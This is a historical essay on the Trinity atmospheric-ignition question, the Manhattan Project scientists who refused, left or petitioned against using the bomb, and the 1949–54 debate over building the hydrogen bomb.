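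The last obstacle to ignition was Compton scattering. X-rays leave a small hot region without hitting anything, but in a large one they collide with hot electrons and, on average, carry away some of the electrons' energy. An X-ray travels roughly 40 metres or more through air between collisions. A fireball would have to be large to keep its alpha particles, but a large fireball would also lose energy faster this way. The paper predicted that this effect would put out any reaction within a few hundred metres.

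"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" acknowledged a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". It also warned that a reaction which stopped after a few hundred metres could still be catastrophic worldwide, through ground shock and radioactive contamination. That was reasonable on the paper's figures, since fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons. The paper concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

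LA-602 is the most detailed record of the reasoning, but it is dated 13 months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which has never been published. The evidence that they had settled the matter before the test is therefore the official history, Bethe's memory and whatever can be inferred from LA-602, which was written with the knowledge that Trinity had not ignited the atmosphere. These sources agree, but a dated calculation from 1943 would be better evidence.

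### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he said he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three in one million chance that the explosion would vaporise the earth. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

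In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept. Later writers often treat this figure as the physicists' estimate of the risk, and some change the number. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea.

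Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He was surely right that LA-602 does not support the figure of three in a million. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two rates of energy flow, and nothing in the report converts it into a probability of disaster. The conditions determine whether nitrogen burns, so repeating the same test a million times would not produce three catastrophes.

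But someone can be unsure whether a calculation is correct, and Teller wrote about the danger in that sense in a letter to Fermi on 31 October 1945, only three and a half months after Trinity. He said there was "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but that "the risks were greater when the first atomic bomb was tested", because the physicists' conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier uncertainty look larger by comparison. Still, his letter is the earliest surviving statement by one of the people who did the work, and it is hard to reconcile with Bethe's later view that probability had never been involved. Bethe also remembered his 1942 result as "incredibly unlikely", which is weaker than "simply impossible", so he probably became more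 certain as the evidence grew.

Buck's account may be inaccurate, since it was published 17 years after the events, by a novelist. If it is accurate, Compton had a rule for stopping, which few people in this history did. The rule may not have been strict enough. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. His remark about Nazi slavery set a stricter standard than the rule. If losing to Germany was better than any chance of ending mankind, the race against a German bomb programme could not justify taking this particular risk. Germany had in any case surrendered by the time of the test.

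### Was the checking good enough?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's question seriously but thinks they checked it under poor conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, so a calculation on which everyone's life might depend received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people doing the calculation also wanted the bomb to go ahead. And arguably no single country, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for everybody else that the checking was sufficient. Ord suggests the project could have appointed one team to make the best case against proceeding and another to work through the problem independently.

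He supports this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists badly miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only one, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion. The other, lithium-7, contributed more, and the bomb yielded three times the 5 megatons they had expected. According to FPRI (2015), a foreign policy institute, radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, in what was supposed to be a safe area. All 23 of the crew had radiation sickness by the time they reached port, and the radio operator later died.

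If Los Alamos could get that wrong after years of further work, Ord argues, nobody should put the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation below 1%. If the chance was exactly 1%, the total risk would be under three in a million only if fewer than three in 10,000 such errors hid a real danger of ignition. That may well have been true, but it needs a separate argument, because the calculation's safe result doesn't establish it.

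The main reply is that the physics was well understood. Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that the result depended on the electric repulsion between nuclei, one of the best-known quantities in the subject. An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to Trinity, which fell short of heating even the smaller sphere of air by a factor of about 250,000. LA-602 also checked for overlooked reactions, including those of protons and alpha particles with nitrogen, but according to Wiescher and Langanke it missed at least one. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the amount of it in the atmosphere. This omission was of the same kind as the lithium-7 one, though it had no bearing on ignition.

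Hydrogen bombs made the question harder because they released up to a thousand times more energy than Trinity. LA-602 had already warned that burning deuterium might be more dangerous than fission, since less of its energy would be lost as radiation inside the bomb. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. This was the further work they had asked for, and it supported their conclusion. But Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the experiments, said that nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the measurements.

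In 1979, the year the government declassified LA-602, Weaver and Wood published a fuller analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances". They calculated that such an explosion would be possible in the sea only if it had about twenty times as much deuterium as it does, and that even then igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever exploded.

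Both men worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, but they published in an open physics journal where anyone could look for a mistake. Dudley seems to have partly prompted their study by asking for someone to rerun the calculations on a modern computer. His physics was poor, and the specialists who answered him were openly scornful, but his complaint appears to have helped produce the kind of public examination that Ord thinks should have come first. The 1979 result shows that the physicists of 1945 were right about the atmosphere, but not that they had checked carefully enough, because the Trinity test would not have ignited it even if they had been careless.

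The episode is a weak precedent for people who believe their work could kill everyone and carry on regardless. By July 1945, Bethe did not believe the bomb could do this. Teller later described a risk from relying on long extrapolations, but he did not suggest that he had expected a disaster. Compton is the one person who may have knowingly accepted a small chance of one, and the evidence for that is Buck's disputed article. The physicists found a possible catastrophe, investigated it and largely dismissed it before going ahead. They can still be criticized for substituting their own checks for everyone else's.

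## Scientists who left, refused or petitioned

Most of the physicists who feared the atomic bomb were afraid of what governments would do with it, which they could not predict by calculation. Several of them helped to start the work anyway because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who then left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. Some scientists in Chicago stayed on the project and tried to change how the government would use the bomb.

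### Why they began

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. When news of fission spread in January 1939, he urged other physicists to keep their work secret too. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. According to Ord, the group published measurements in April showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. Szilard had more success in America, where Enrico Fermi agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. German physicists relied on a faulty measurement of their own, gave up on graphite reactors and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, so the secrecy may have slowed them down.

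By then Szilard was also pressing for an American project. In August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazism working in Birmingham, made the case for an atomic bomb to the British government in March 1940. They showed that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry (Nagamiya 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). Their memorandum also warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They had no evidence of a German bomb, but the physics was public, and the only defence they could see was the threat of retaliating with the same weapon. They therefore recommended starting work at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

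This is unusually good evidence of motive, because they wrote it before the work began. Frisch gave much the same explanation in his memoir almost forty years later: Britain was at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too. But the argument only supports having a bomb to deter a German one, not dropping one on a country that has none.

A few people rejected the argument from the start. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names Max Born and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, among the leading physicists who refused to take part in the wartime project. Einstein came to regret his letter, and told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

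### Was there a race?

Germany started its nuclear project first. It was under way by April 1939, according to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, and until 1942 the Americans mostly believed they were behind. But Germany largely gave up on a bomb that year, because it would have come too late for the war and arms factories needed the labour and materials.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, concludes that the American scientists were not in a race with anyone and mainly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project in the peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. A bomb built in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death, when international control might have been more likely to succeed. The estimate of a decade is a guess, and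 it assumes that neither Britain nor the Soviet Union would have built a bomb much sooner than that.

The scientists' defence is that they could not have known about the German decision. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. Given what people knew in 1940, starting the work was reasonable. Continuing in 1943 and 1944 without knowing whether there was still a rival is harder to defend. The Allies had no firm answer until late 1944, when the American intelligence mission Alsos reached Strasbourg and found that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Groves, says that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news so that the scientists would keep working. If Franck's group in Chicago described its fears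 accurately, it either had not heard the news by May 1945 or was not convinced by it.

Many of the scientists joined the project because of the race with Germany, but the people in charge had other reasons to finish it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes Groves's note of a talk with the undersecretary of war on 27 March 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but that the work had to continue. Groves added that any hesitation to use the bomb would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project. A military committee had already discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943.

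### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had worked out the same deterrence argument as Frisch and Peierls, and he came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked him, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also talked with Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race between East and West. He could see how long the bomb was taking even the Americans, which made a German one look unlikely. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave.

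The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick dossier as evidence. Rotblat could show that agents had invented some of the conversations in it. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, without a box of research notes and letters that had disappeared on the train to New York. Unlike many researchers who resign from AI companies, Rotblat could not publish his reasons, so his departure had no chance of persuading his colleagues.

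Rotblat had talked earlier with some of the scientists who stayed, and long afterwards with others, about their reasons. Most often they mentioned scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in a BBC interview late in his life that he had been so busy racing to finish that he forgot to think about why he had joined.

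Historians have since complicated Rotblat's account of why he left. He admitted in the essay that he had left out personal elements and that they were not unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris to see their old chief, Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could ease the quarrel by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also wanted him in Liverpool. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's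 papers are inconsistent with parts of his account.

Rotblat left about eight months after the dinner, which counts against popular versions in which Groves's remark drove him out, but he did not claim that it had. He told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the Alsos findings had decided him, and he said in 1998 that he had stayed until then because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut.

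None of this shows that his moral reason was false. Chadwick may have wanted Rotblat to go at the same time that Rotblat wanted to leave, and Brown calls the true circumstances "far more complicated" but no less noble. The cover story was probably partly true, since Rotblat had heard nothing of his wife for years. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her. Still, the clearest statement of his motive is testimony from forty years later, and his break with weapons work was less complete than the legend suggests. According to Wellerstein, he taught nuclear physics for some years afterwards to people he knew would join the British bomb programme.

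### The Franck Report

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had solved their main problems by 1944 and had time to think about what would come after the war. A committee of seven, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, finished a report to the secretary of war on 11 June 1945. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and set off an arms race. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, they wrote, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) points out that the committee therefore did not oppose every use of the bomb.

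The Franck Report also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. In that case, it said, America should hide the bomb for as long as possible, so that rivals would join the race late and "on the basis of guesswork". Soviet spies were already inside the project, which weakened this argument. The report also predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. This was roughly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

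The report came too late to have much chance of changing the decision. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, had agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded Franck's report with a covering memo that Byers thinks he wrote to blunt its effect. Within days a panel of four scientists (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used.

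### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, also tried to reach the president directly. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard softened it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities, including the danger of "opening the door to an era of devastation".

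Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the petition. Higher totals, such as the 155 in The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, apparently include signatures on other versions and signatures from the Oak Ridge uranium plant, where the army stopped people from circulating it. Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

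Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that Groves kept it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues that it mattered to go on record however small the chance of success. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent under far greater danger, while they themselves risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He somewhat underestimated the risk. On the day he wrote that letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, asking for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point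 of brusqueness". Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important". Most signers stopped working on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

In the same month, Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, poll its scientists. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he received 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

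| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective for a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese witnesses, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
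| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could claim a majority, since about 83% wanted some kind of demonstration and 87% chose an option that allowed full military use in the end. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over open water or the destruction of a naval base with everyone in it. None of the five options was to stop making bombs, and neither Franck's committee nor Szilard's petitioners asked for that.

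### Later refusals

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war. When a researcher on guided missiles asked for one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* printed his letter in January 1947. He wrote that such missiles were useful only for killing civilians indiscriminately, and that after Hiroshima a scientist could no longer treat sharing information as innocent. The researcher could still ask the government for the paper, as Wiener pointed out, so the refusal was mostly a public statement, and Wiener had no rival to worry about when he made it.

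Many more scientists refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He argued that nobody could trust the software because it couldn't be tested under realistic conditions before an attack, and that neither superpower would therefore dare to rely on it and disarm. By his account, some colleagues accepted the technical point but thought the money would pay for useful research. Meanwhile, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI funds. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists had signed it, including more than half the faculty of the top 20 American physics departments.

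The signers gave opponents in Congress evidence that experts doubted the plan, and the government never built the shield. But SDI was also very expensive and technically difficult, and the Cold War ended, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. Many signers gave up little by signing, because they would never have applied for SDI money.

### Influence from inside and outside

Neither Rotblat, who had quietly left the Manhattan Project, nor Franck and Szilard, who stayed and had access to officials, changed the decision to bomb Japan in the summer of 1945. The scientists with the most access, Oppenheimer and Compton, used it to recommend an attack.

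Those who stayed had more influence once the bomb was no longer secret. In 1945 and 1946 scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos successfully lobbied Congress for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy. John Simpson, who had signed the petition, was the first chairman of the Chicago group. Fermi was still an insider in 1949, when he and Isidor Rabi opposed the hydrogen bomb. But Rotblat also became influential, through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. People listened to him partly because he had been at Los Alamos. Working on the bomb gave authority to those who left as well as those who stayed. This is awkward, because anyone tempted to join a dangerous project can tell themselves they will need that authority later.

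Adding or losing one physicist made little difference to a project as large as the Manhattan Project. A few people could have made a larger difference in 1939, before governments had committed to building a bomb. In a letter printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Cherwell recalled that before the war Szilard had wanted scientists to agree never to use chain reactions for lethal purposes. Such a pact would have removed the reason to race, but only if physicists in Germany had joined it and kept to it, and Szilard could not even persuade Joliot-Curie to delay publishing a paper.

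## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

In October 1949, before committing itself, the US government asked a few scientists whether it should make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Szilard had lacked that opportunity ten years earlier. The scientists advised against the effort, and President Truman overruled them three months later. Within two years some of the bomb's leading opponents were helping to build it. Oppenheimer, who had chaired the advisers, later explained his change of mind by calling the new design "technically sweet". The phrase explains less about this case than people suggest when they quote it to show that scientists cannot resist an interesting problem.

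### A bomb with no maximum size

Above a certain mass, uranium-235 or plutonium can start a chain reaction by itself. The designers of a fission bomb must prevent this until the moment of firing, which gets harder as they add fuel. Deuterium, the main fuel of a hydrogen bomb, has no such critical mass and burns only if something heats it enough. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the five heads of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, compared a fission bomb to a match that would light the deuterium. Only the amount of deuterium, which was cheap, would then limit the size of the explosion.

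The planners expected the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy about 100 times the area. One bomb could still devastate hundreds of square miles, and a ship could carry a larger bomb than any aircraft could.

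Teller and Fermi discussed the idea of a hydrogen bomb early in 1942, and most of the leading scientists changed their minds about it afterwards. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the bomb during the war, opposed it after Hiroshima, and supported slow research on it from 1947. Compton wrote in September 1945 that he and his colleagues would rather lose a war than win it with such a weapon, but by 1947 or 1948 he wanted the United States to be the first to have one. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and several scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

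### The committee's advice

Eight of the nine members of the commission's scientific advisory panel, the General Advisory Committee, met in Washington at the end of October. The physicist Herbert York stresses in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee opposed only the Super in its report (1949). It wanted more fissile material, atomic bombs for battlefield use, and "boosters", which are fission bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to work more efficiently.

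All eight agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort, and they hoped that somehow nobody would develop the weapon. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it.

Some of the committee's doubts were technical. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, and reactors that made tritium could not use the same neutrons to make plutonium. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, estimated in December that one hydrogen bomb would use up the material and reactor time for eight fission bombs, and that thirty fission bombs could replace it against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs,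 he thought the hydrogen bomb would be only two or three times cheaper for the same area of destruction.

The committee's members put the chance of success within five years at "better than even", so these doubts were not the main reason for their advice. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". They argued that a weapon with no inherent limit to its destructive power might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They also wrote that building a super bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs.

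In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher words, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they were less absolute about what to do. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, which left room for the United States to go ahead if the Soviet Union refused. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

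Several members had changed their minds within days. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Fermi argued on the Saturday of the meeting for exploring the bomb and deciding later whether to use it, and Rabi also disagreed with Conant. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had signed their annex opposing the bomb. Conant, who had said it would be built "over my dead body", seems to have persuaded the others. The committee held to its position when it met again in December, but it never explained why it had supported slow work towards the same weapon for nearly three years.

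### The case for going ahead

Teller told Los Alamos in October that America's situation would be hopeless if the Russians demonstrated a Super first. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Congress that for the first time they feared losing a war. Their evidence of a Soviet project was thin. They pointed out that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on the problems involved, and reasoned that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs would want to leap ahead. They were inferring what a sensible rival would do, much as Frisch and Peierls had with Germany.

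Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He was one of the two members of the Atomic Energy Commission who favoured the bomb if diplomacy failed. He doubted that moral arguments would dissuade "a government of atheists", or that the Kremlin would believe an American promise to abstain. The Commission had warned that about ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, and Strauss replied that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

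In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. They thought these and other military considerations "decisively" outweighed any moral objections.

The most detailed reply to the committee came from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. He argued that if the Super would accomplish no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to object to it in particular, and if it was far more destructive, its military value could not be doubted. He also saw no moral difference between one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that did the same.

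The committee partly answered the first point by arguing that only two or three Soviet cities were big enough to need a Super, so it might add little to America's military power while making a much larger catastrophe possible later. DuBridge answered the second without claiming that the atomic bomb was moral. He argued that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was a reason to improve it. But McMahon was right that a government willing to destroy a city with twenty bombs would find it hard to explain why it objected to doing so with one.

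### Truman's order

The commissioners voted three to two against developing the bomb at that time. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the secretary of defence to advise him. Acheson was the swing vote. After listening to Oppenheimer, he asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

On 31 January 1950 the three men took Truman a recommendation to proceed, which Lilienthal had joined reluctantly, and Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) ordered a study of whether the weapon was technically feasible and barred the release of further official information without his approval. On 10 March, after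 learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, he secretly ordered preparations for production, although the scientists did not yet know whether they could build the bomb.

In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported developing the bomb and 18% opposed it, though about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Several opponents believed they had lost because of secrecy. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations and the pressure from Congress.

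### What Teller and Ulam changed

The prospects for the bomb got worse for a year after Truman's announcement. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction in deuterium would die out. According to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was "still impossible to say" in August whether any such weapon was feasible or worth its cost. Estimates of how much tritium the bomb would need kept rising. In November the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

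Early in 1951 Ulam took a new idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work. The older designs relied on a fission bomb to heat the fusion fuel. In the new design, X-rays from the fission bomb would carry its energy to the fuel and compress it to a high density. The Super suddenly looked practical and fairly cheap. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the principle in the Pacific with a device called Mike, which exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. Mike used liquid deuterium, but the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 used solid fuel and was easy to adapt for aircraft.

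### How the opponents came to help

In October 1949 Hans Bethe considered joining Teller. He first talked with another physicist, Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that even if America won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, they would not want to preserve the world that was left. In February 1950 Bethe told the director of Los Alamos that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He added that he might reconsider if war broke out.

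War broke out in Korea that June, and Bethe agreed to consult on the project. He still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible, which would have spared both countries. After Teller and Ulam's idea ended that hope, he joined the effort fully. He had always said he would support the work if the Russians might get the bomb first, and he now thought they might.

Fermi also went to Los Alamos in 1950, where he helped show that the existing design would probably fail. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had not taken part in the debate, was reluctant to join until Niels Bohr asked him over breakfast whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler later tried unsuccessfully to recruit his former student Richard Feynman. He told Feynman that he put the chance of war by September 1951 at 40% or more, and that Feynman would make more of a difference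 at Princeton than anywhere else in the country.

### What Oppenheimer said in 1954

According to Ulam, Oppenheimer seemed glad to hear of the technical difficulties in 1950. In June 1951 he hosted a meeting in Princeton on the new design, and by Teller's account he supported it warmly. Some of the bomb's advocates never trusted his change of mind. Strauss had already accused him of "sabotaging" the programme, and by 1954 Strauss was chairman of the commission, which had suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against Oppenheimer included opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's order. He made his remark about "technically sweet" work while answering those charges.

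Speaking of the 1951 hydrogen bomb design, he said that people who see something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and that any debate over how to use it has to wait until it works. He added, "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb." He did not think anyone had opposed making the atomic bomb, though there had been some debate about what to do with it afterwards. He found it hard to imagine that the committee's report on the hydrogen bomb would have had the same tone if its members had known in late 1949 what they learned by early 1951.

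Oppenheimer's account of the atomic bomb was roughly right about his own laboratory. Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, quotes Bethe telling the same hearing that the scientists there had started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan. But Born and Meitner had refused to work on the bomb, and Rotblat had left before it was finished. Oppenheimer's rule fits the hydrogen bomb less well. He and his colleagues had argued about that weapon more than a year before anyone knew how to make it, and had lost the argument.

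Oppenheimer also had a strong reason to attribute his opposition to a bad design, since that made him look like a practical adviser who changed his mind when the facts changed. The report he signed in 1949 does not support that explanation very well. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of his cross-examination by Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer. Robb asked whether the report's annex had said that a super bomb should never be produced. "Yes, it did," Oppenheimer replied. When Robb asked whether that meant opposing only a crash programme, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

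### Curiosity, feasibility and the Soviet Union

Some of the scientists were drawn to the problem. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, said in 1945 that another test like Trinity "might even be FUN". Ulam wrote that he had never thought it immoral to calculate physical phenomena. Neither man had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but Bethe and Fermi had, and they went back to work on it when the design was ugly and apparently failing. Curiosity may have made their return easier, but the appeal of a later idea cannot have caused it.

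The new design removed some objections. In his testimony Oppenheimer called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", and DuBridge's complaint about wasted fission bombs mostly no longer applied by 1952. A cheaper bomb also had more military value to set against its dangers, so someone weighing the two could honestly have changed sides. But the majority's main objection was that a bomb of unlimited power threatened mankind, and this became more serious once there was a workable design. If Oppenheimer still believed what he had signed, his conduct in 1951 conflicted sharply with his belief.

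Fear of a Soviet bomb explains Bethe's conduct best. He named the conditions that would change his mind before they arose, which is better evidence of his motive than a reason given afterwards. Fermi's annex was also conditional, and in 1954 he told the hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born". That fear does not explain Oppenheimer's conduct, because the majority annex considered the possibility of a Soviet Super and still recommended against an American one.

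Refusal would probably also have had some effect. Unlike the Manhattan Project scientists by 1944, the Americans had a real rival this time. York says that both countries started high-priority programmes around the turn of 1950. The first Soviet bomb comparable to the American Supers came in November 1955. York thinks that if the United States had held back, the Soviet Union would probably have taken until 1957 or 1958, because it would not have had the Mike test to show that a better design existed, or the test's fallout to analyse.

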